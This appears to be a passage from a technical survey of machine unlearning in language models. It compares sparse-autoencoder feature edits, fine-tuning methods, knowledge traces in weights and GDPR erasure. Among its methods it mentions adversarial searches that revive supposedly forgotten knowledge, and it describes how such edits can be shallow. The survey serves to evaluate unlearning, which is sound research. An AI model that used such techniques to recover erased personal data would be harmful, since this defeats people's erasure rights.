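A high selectivity score limits the damage to other text, at least on average. If every selected feature scores at least s_min, Zehavi and colleagues prove that

average change on background text ≤ (α / s_min) × (total average activation of the selected features on the author)

The best configuration of the single-block contrastive SAE on Qwen had a threshold of 12.7. If a feature has an average activation of 5 on the author and a decoder direction of length 1, subtracting it with α = 8 moves the vectors for text about the author by 40 on average, measured on the rescaled activations. With this threshold, the vectors for background text move by at most 40/12.7, or about 3.1, on average.

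The proof follows almost directly from the definition of the score. Subtracting a feature that is 12.7 times as active on the author as on the background moves the background 12.7 times less than the author. But an average change of 3.1 could mean a small change at every token, or a change of about 315 at one token in a hundred and none elsewhere, which would be far worse for whatever those tokens are about. The limit also doesn't account for the direction of the change, and a short move in one direction can affect the output more than a long move in another.

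Most of the selected features may not have reached the threshold of 12.7 anyway. On average, an author's five best features in this SAE had a mean score of about 4.0. Five such scores add up to about 20, which is less than twice the threshold, so a typical author can have at most one feature above it. For an author with none, the method uses the best feature available, which scores between 4.0 and 12.7. The limit on background changes then rises from 8 percent of the change on the author's text to as much as 25 percent.

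The limit also grows with the number of people. If ten authors each have a feature with a score of 12.7, and all ten features are equally active, the combined change on background text could reach 79 percent of the change that one feature makes on its own author's text. For a hundred authors, it could reach almost eight times that change. The actual change may be much smaller, but the proof no longer guarantees that.

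### Results on three small models

The contrastive loss made features more selective. The next table gives results for Qwen, averaged over authors and five complete runs. The similarity gap is the average similarity between two tokens from the same author minus the average similarity between an author's token and a background token. The last column is derived from the selectivity score. For a feature with that score, it gives the average change on background text as a share of the average change on the author's text.

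| SAE | Similarity gap | Selectivity of the top five features | Background change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.01 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Contrastive, one block | 0.27 | 4.0 | 25% |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.43 | 24.5 | 4% |

The standard SAE's best features were hardly specific to an author. Subtracting one would disturb unrelated text about half as much as the text it was meant to affect.

In theory, if the contrastive loss with τ = 0.1 brings A⁻/A⁺ within a factor of two of its lowest possible value for every token, the average similarity to the background is at most 0.1 and the average similarity within an author is at least 0.5. The gap between them is then at least 0.4. The single-block SAE fell short of this, with a gap of 0.27 on text held back from training.

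To choose settings for each method, Zehavi and colleagues used a margin based on the probabilities the model gives to correct answers:

margin = ½(P_retain + P_holdout) − P_forget

The table shows the best margin each method reached. NMF, or non-negative matrix factorisation, is an older way of splitting vectors into parts.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.020 | about 0 | 0.020 |
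| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

A model that gives every correct answer a probability of zero has a margin of 0, so the standard SAE was barely better than a broken model on Qwen and Llama. The contrastive versions did about as well as the two fine-tuning methods. The final runs measured how much utility the model lost as the forgetting got stronger. In these, SCALPEL was again competitive with RMU and gradient difference on all three models, but not clearly better.

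SCALPEL's features were six times as selective as those of the single-block SAE, but the two margins differ by no more than 0.002 on any model. The margin may not reflect the benefit of greater selectivity. When Zehavi and colleagues subtracted 50 features one at a time, the more selective features generally preserved more knowledge of the retained authors for the same amount of forgetting.

The definition of the margin may explain this. Judging by the name, the "holdout" authors were not in the model's training data. If so, P_holdout is low whichever method is used, and even perfect retention and complete forgetting would give a margin only slightly above 0.5. All four leading methods would then be close to the maximum.

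They would also have suppressed the correct answers too much. A retain-only model has learned no more about the forgotten authors than about the holdout authors, so P_forget and P_holdout are about equal and its margin is roughly ½(P_retain − P_holdout), which is less than 0.5. Any margin above 0.5 therefore requires the model to assign the correct answers a lower probability than a model that had never learned them would. TOFU was designed to measure how closely a model resembles the retain-only one, but the experimenters chose these settings using a measure that gives higher scores to models that suppress the answers below the retain-only level.

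### What the standard SAE stands for

The standard SAE's failure is weak evidence about how public dictionaries would perform. Zehavi and colleagues trained it from scratch on text from TOFU and Wikipedia, choosing from sizes between 64 and 8,192 features. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 features and were trained on far more varied text. The best contrastive SAE for Qwen had 1,024 features, fewer than the number of dimensions in the vector it reconstructed. A dictionary that small has little room for features specific to an author unless the training loss favors them.

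A public dictionary wouldn't have been a fair replacement, though. It was trained before the model learned about these authors, so it can't contain a feature for any of them. An ordinary SAE could do much better than it did here on a famous person who appears often in the training data of both the model and the dictionary. Zehavi and colleagues expect their advantage to shrink for targets that account for more of the model's activity.

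The models were also small, at 1 to 2 billion parameters, and it isn't known whether the results would hold for larger ones.

### Ten authors or twenty

The paper is inconsistent about how many authors the method removed. The captions for the main results refer to forget10, which contains 20 authors. But the researchers tuned the methods on forget05, which contains ten, and their discussion of limitations refers to "all ten authors".

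SCALPEL almost certainly removed ten authors throughout, and the captions probably reflect a confusion between 10 authors and 10 percent. The final runs used 13,000 passages about the forgotten authors. Ten authors have 200 questions between them, which makes exactly 65 versions of each question. That matches the procedure, which used the original plus 16 templates, each in its first form and in three back-translations (1 + 16 × 4 = 65). Twenty authors have 400 questions, which would make 32.5 versions of each. The test of 50 single features also used ten authors, with five features each.

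### Authors who share a feature

Several of the ten authors shared some of their five best features, so making the model forget all ten meant removing far fewer than 50 features. Zehavi and colleagues point out that this overlap saves memory and computation, but that removing a feature to forget one author could also affect another.

The contrastive loss separates each author from the background but not from the other forgotten authors, so two authors can share a feature without penalty. A small dictionary encourages this sharing. In the extreme case, a feature could respond to every author to be forgotten and to nobody else. It would have an excellent selectivity score for each of them without representing any of them individually.

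The benchmark can't measure any harm from authors sharing features, because the model is supposed to forget all ten. In practice, an author might withdraw the request to be forgotten, or a court might overturn it. The operator would then have to stop subtracting that author's features, and the model might start answering questions about other authors who share them. An experimenter could test for this by training SCALPEL on ten authors, subtracting the features of only one, and asking the model about the other nine. Adding the other nine to each author's negative examples might prevent the sharing, but would require a larger dictionary.

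New requests are a more immediate difficulty. To remove an eleventh author, the operator must either retrain SCALPEL on all eleven or add a second SAE, which slows every query. Retraining also means keeping the text about the first ten authors, which is awkward if those authors asked for their data to be deleted.

### Simpler directions, and a test on real people

SCALPEL's training uses labels showing which text belongs to which author. With the same labels, an experimenter could average the model's activations on an author's text, subtract the average for background text, and remove the resulting direction from the activations. This *difference of means* requires no dictionary and takes minutes to compute. It is missing from the main comparison, so it is unclear how much of SCALPEL's success depends on having an SAE.

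Related methods already work on TOFU. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, compute

r = (average vector for prompts the model declines to answer) − (average vector for the forget set)

and then fine-tune one weight matrix so that vectors for the forget set move by r and all others stay where they are. *TULIP* (2026), which appeared in the same month as SCALPEL, describes a version with an adjustable multiplier on r. After the change, the model tends to say that it can't answer the question. Shen and colleagues measure success by

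D = 100 × √(F² + (1 − G)²)

where F is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for the forget set, and G is the same for the retain set. Lower scores are better. On Llama 2 7B, LUNAR scored 14.9 on TOFU and gradient difference 37.2. A model retrained without the forgotten data scored 31.7, because its wrong guesses shared words with the right answers. The measure therefore favours a model that refuses over one that has truly never heard of the author. Shen and colleagues also report that LUNAR handles successive requests well, which SCALPEL can't yet do cheaply.

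Training a dictionary for each person may also be unnecessary. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) used public dictionaries to make models forget 100 real people from the RWKU benchmark. They looked for features that distinguish names the model knows from names it doesn't, rather than features specific to one person, such as Stephen King. To find them, they compared how often each feature fired on the two groups of names. Invented people from TOFU can serve as the unknown names.

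They then fine-tuned the model to treat the target's name as an unknown one. For the last token of the name, the loss at each layer is

L = Σ_known max(z + 1, 0) + Σ_unknown max(1 − z, 0)

Here z is a feature's value before the SAE sets negative values to zero. The loss stops falling once every "known" feature is at −1 or below and every "unknown" feature is at 1 or above, so the training has a natural end point, unlike gradient ascent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this method and the best competing method on each model, after fine-tuning with a limit on how much other knowledge could be lost.

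| Model | Method | About the target | About other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 56.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known and unknown features | 46.8 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradient ascent | 71.6 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Known and unknown features | 57.1 | 82.2 |

The models could still answer about half the questions, so the forgetting was far from complete. But the method was tested on real people and larger models, had almost no effect on other knowledge, and works even if the dictionary has no feature for the person. One weakness is that the loss function acts on the end of a name, so its effect on people with the same surname would need a separate check.

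It also suggests a way past one of SCALPEL's limits, which is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zehavi and colleagues propose using SCALPEL's features to guide permanent changes to the weights. Yamashita and colleagues have done this with features shared by all known people, and *CRISP* has done it with features for whole topics, but no one has tested it with features trained on one individual.

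### Whether labels answer the case against SAEs

A remaining objection is that SAEs are the wrong tool for a target someone can name in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, base this objection on a pattern in earlier results. In one study, SAE features gave no advantage over the model's raw activations on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In another, covering 500 concepts, simple classifiers and prompting detected concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about them. By contrast, SAEs did well at finding which themes make a headline popular.

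Peng and colleagues offer two reasons. An SAE's copy of a token's vector can't contain more information about the token than the original, so a classifier that uses the original has an advantage. Unreliable features also matter more in some tasks than in others. A researcher who uses an SAE to find a promising theme can check the theme directly in the text and then discard the SAE. But if a feature for a person misses a fifth of the mentions, an edit that depends on it will miss them too.

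Training with labels addresses part of this objection. On the same models and much the same text, adding labels raised the margin from between 0.07 and 0.31 to more than 0.5. The poor record of SAEs on known targets may therefore come partly from training them without labels for the target. Researchers working on image generators have also trained SAEs with labels. For example, *SAEmnesia*, by Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, uses supervised SAEs to erase concepts.

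However, an SAE trained with labels should be compared with other methods that can use them. SCALPEL matched RMU and gradient difference but wasn't compared with the simplest alternative, so there is no evidence yet that a dictionary is worth the extra work. Its remaining advantage is that someone could inspect the edit, which is a short list of features. That would be more useful if the features had clear meanings, but Zehavi and colleagues judge them by their scores, and a feature shared by several unrelated authors may be hard to interpret.

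A direct test would give a difference-of-means direction, a linear classifier and SCALPEL the same labelled text about the same ten authors, then compare how much knowledge of the remaining authors the model loses with each method at equal levels of forgetting. In the 2026 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs will prove useful for known concepts too. Even if the simpler methods did better, an ordinary SAE could still help before the edit. Listing the features active in text about a person could show which colleagues, places and subjects share those features, and so which questions belong in the retain set.

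## Whether the person is forgotten or only left unmentioned

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, suppressed a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 and tested whether the model could still produce, comprehend and translate French. The edit suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension intact, along with its general reasoning as measured by MMLU. The study concludes that edits to SAE features change what a model tends to say but not what it knows. It also raises the possibility that fine-tuning works the same way.

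If the same split occurred with a person, the model would never bring up Harry Potter and would fail when asked who he is, but it could still follow a conversation about him and notice a false statement about his friends. That might satisfy an operator who only wants the model to avoid the subject. It would be much less useful to someone who had asked to be forgotten, because an untested question could still bring out the facts.

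### How far a result about French carries over

A model can say the same thing in different languages, so its choice of language is largely separate from its meaning. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature switched the output language with up to 90 percent success while preserving the meaning. A fact about a person, however, is part of the meaning. A feature for Harry Potter might help the model both recognise his name and write "Hogwarts", so zeroing it would damage both abilities. Stopping a model from mentioning a person without affecting what it knows about them may therefore be harder than stopping it from writing in French without affecting its meaning.

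Some languages are also harder to remove than others. *LangFIR* (2026) ablated two language-specific features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in loss on text in different languages. The loss generally rose substantially only for the target language, and it rose more when the edit was in a later layer. However, ablating the English features barely changed the loss in most layers. The suggested reason is that English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features. A person with no feature of their own probably resembles English in this respect, so zeroing one or two features might affect neither the model's output about that person nor the information it stores about them.

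The French result also leaves open where the model's comprehension comes from. Reading French could depend on other features, such as those for individual French words, and suppressing these as well might have damaged comprehension. Some of it could also lie in the reconstruction error, which no feature edit can reach. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures an SAE's fidelity as

1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

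This measure is stricter than it may seem. An error with a quarter of the vector's squared length is half as long as the vector, so the fidelity is only 0.5.

Stronger edits have affected more than a model's ability to produce the answer. The conditional clamp of Muhamed and colleagues and the weight changes of *CRISP* both brought accuracy on multiple-choice questions close to guessing, even though the right answer was among the options. "Shallow" is therefore a fair description of the French edit, but not necessarily of every edit based on SAE features.

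### Stating, recognising and using a fact

A test of whether a model has forgotten a person should check whether it can state facts about them, recognise true statements about them, and use the facts in an inference. The questions below test all three abilities with the same fact about Harry Potter, so differences between the scores don't come from some facts having been learned better than others.

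| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating | Who is Harry Potter's godfather? | Sirius Black |
| Recognising | True or false: Harry Potter's godfather is Sirius Black. | True |
| Using | Harry Potter's godfather shares his first name with a star. Which constellation is that star in? | Canis Major |

The last answer contains no words from the books, so a model edited only to be less likely to write "Hogwarts" or "Sirius" should still be able to give it.

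The recognition test needs an equal number of false statements, such as "Harry Potter's godfather is Remus Lupin", because a model that answers "false" every time would otherwise seem to have forgotten everything. The share of true statements the model accepts minus the share of false ones it accepts is a better score than accuracy. For example, a model might accept 90 percent of the true statements and 20 percent of the false ones before the edit, a difference of 70 points. If it accepts 10 percent of each afterwards, the difference is zero, and the model can no longer tell them apart. If it accepts 50 percent of the true statements and 10 percent of the false ones, it has become more reluctant to agree but can still distinguish them, with a difference of 40 points.

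To answer the inference question, the model must also know which constellation contains Sirius, so the experimenter should ask that separately. The model might also guess Sirius without knowing anything about the books, because it is the brightest star in the night sky. Asking the same question about an invented boy's godfather would show how often this happens. A small model may be unable to combine two facts even before the edit, so only questions that the unedited model answers correctly should count.

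Another control would test whether the edited model can still read a prompt that names Harry Potter. The prompt could say that he sat on a green chair and then ask what colour the chair was. Someone who had never heard of him could answer. If the edited model can't, it may be failing the other questions because his name disrupts its processing. If it can, but fails all three parts of the test, forgetting becomes a more plausible explanation. A model that fails only the stating part has probably just stopped mentioning him.

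The published experiments with SAE features mostly covered one ability per target:

| Experiment | Target | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning* | Harry Potter | Stating |
| Farrell and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Recognising |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Recognising |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Harry Potter books | Stating |
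| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Harry Potter and ten other subjects | Stating |
| *CRISP* | Harry Potter | Recognising |

The course project in the first row zeroed one feature at a time in Gemma 2 2B. It graded only the text that the model wrote in response to prompts, so the model could still recognise every fact in the books despite the drop in familiarity. In its work on invented authors, *Neuralyzing the Trace* chose its settings by the probability of the correct answers, which is closest to testing whether the model can state a fact. Some of the biology questions may require an inference, but none of these experiments scored inference separately.

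Researchers who tested two abilities have sometimes found that one was suppressed more than the other. The fine-tuned Harry Potter model that Lynch and colleagues audited had lost most of its familiarity with the books but could still answer trivia questions, and PISCES suppresses open-ended answers much better than multiple-choice ones. The split found for French can therefore also occur with Harry Potter, at least after some changes to the weights.

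### Traces of Harry Potter in the weights

A model that fails every question about a person may still contain the facts. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in the weights of two open models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They examined the MLP vectors that PISCES edits to see which tokens each one promotes. If a vector's highest-scoring tokens clearly belong to one subject, as "Hog", "Herm" and "wand" belong to Harry Potter, the vector is a *knowledge trace* of that subject.

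Each model has 352,256 of these vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30 percent of them, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed a single concept, and reviewed the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to each of these vectors and kept it only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about that concept but left its answers about five other concepts similar. This left 105 vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

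They then made the models forget these subjects with existing methods and checked whether the traces had changed. The table gives average results for Llama. The third column is estimated from the published overlap between the lists of top tokens before and after unlearning. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Cosine similarity to original vector | Top tokens kept, of 200 | Answers about the target | Answers about other subjects |
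|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 199 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 198 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MEMIT | 0.964 | 179 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Erasing the trace | 0.194 | 22 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Gradient difference, NPO and RMU changed answers about the target a great deal but barely changed the traces in the weights. They also changed answers about other subjects almost as much. Erasing the trace changed one vector out of 352,256 and left answers about other subjects nearly the same. Answers about the target still had about half the maximum possible similarity to the originals, so other weights must hold some of the knowledge too.

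Even if a trace is unchanged, the model may no longer use it, because earlier layers may have stopped activating it. Hong and colleagues therefore measured the traces' activation on questions about ten subjects with especially clear traces. The average was 2.50 in the original Llama, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO, a method related to NPO. Using text found by an automated search for ways around the unlearning raised the last two figures to 3.51 and 2.92, above the original model's level without such an attack. The activation of vectors unrelated to the subject barely changed. So fine-tuning had made the traces less active, but the model could still activate them.

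Translating the questions into a less common language, by contrast, lowered the activation to 1.26 and 0.81. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model may use different vectors in other languages. If so, removing a person's traces in English might leave much of the model's information about them accessible in Russian.

Erasing the traces also made the attacks less successful. In Llama, Hong and colleagues could keep the match on other subjects at 0.7 to 0.8 while the match on the target stayed at 0.05 or less under attack. At the same level of retention, the other methods left the target score more than 0.4 higher. This is good evidence that traces matter when they are easy to find. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only the MLPs and that the model may store rarer knowledge in subtler ways. Knowledge about most people is rare in this sense, so a search like theirs could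 completely miss the traces of a private individual.

A clamp leaves every weight unchanged, so comparing the weights before and after would give a cosine similarity of exactly 1 whether or not the clamp worked. It would be more useful to measure the activation of the Harry Potter trace in later layers while the clamp is running. If the trace stays as active as before, the model is probably still retrieving the facts and only failing to output them. If the activation drops sharply, the experimenter could repeat the measurement with adversarial prompts. *Suppression or Deletion* proposes a related test of whether a missing feature can be restored in the model's representations without retraining.

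### What a real person's name still evokes

Yamashita and colleagues made similar measurements on real people, but their method retrains the model to treat a name as unknown instead of ablating that person's own features. For comparison, they trained models with gradient ascent.

They took the model's vector at the last token of a name, such as "King" in "Stephen King", and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens it promoted most. The *attribute rate* is the share of these tokens that also appear in passages about the person, not counting common words and fragments as matches. If 10 of the 50 match, the rate is 20 percent. They averaged the rate over 20 people from the RWKU benchmark, using models trained until they gave no correct answers about the person or reached the limit of 200 rounds.

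In Llama 3.1 8B, all three versions of gradient ascent left the attribute rate almost unchanged, so the name still evoked the same associations in models trained to stop giving the answers. Retraining on the known and unknown features lowered the rate substantially, especially in the middle and later layers.

A second measurement counted how often these features fired on the names. Gradient ascent made the "known" features fire somewhat less but failed to activate the "unknown" ones, while Yamashita and colleagues' method suppressed the first and activated the second. This is weaker evidence than the attribute rate, because their training targets those features directly. The attribute rate is more independent of the training, but it too is measured only at the last token of the name, where the training acts. The model might still produce the same associations in response to "the author of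 *The Shining*". Repeating the measurement with descriptions instead of names would show whether the model had lost the facts or only the link between them and the name.

Yamashita and colleagues also trained these models further than the ones in the main comparison, where they stopped before accuracy on other subjects had fallen by more than 10 percent. When they stopped, Llama could still answer nearly half the questions about the target. The clearest evidence of internal forgetting therefore comes from models that may have lost more of their other knowledge than a user would accept.

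### Whether a filter can count as erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. There are exceptions, for example for freedom of expression. The GDPR does not define what erasure means for a trained model. *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, concludes that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining anyone's personal data from the training set, whether by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely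 to use.

On a strict reading of the GDPR, a clamp can't count as erasure because the data is still in the weights. Yamashita and colleagues take this view, and the EDPB notes that measures affecting a model's output may do nothing to stop extraction by someone with direct access. On a more lenient reading, data counts as erased if nobody can realistically obtain it. The EDPB accepts that authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, so an operator with private weights and a well-tested clamp could argue that the lenient reading covers them. The EDPB also lists output filters, and techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training, among the measures that can reduce the impact on individuals. But it presents them as supporting measures, some of which go beyond what the law requires, and doesn't say that they amount to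 erasure. The strict reading seems stronger for a clamp, particularly since a clamp for one person does nothing about everyone else in the training data and so can't make the model anonymous. The EDPB leaves the assessment to national authorities, and Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, expects them to diverge. With a conditional clamp, the operator also has to keep a list of features that identifies the person for as long as the model is supposed to forget them.
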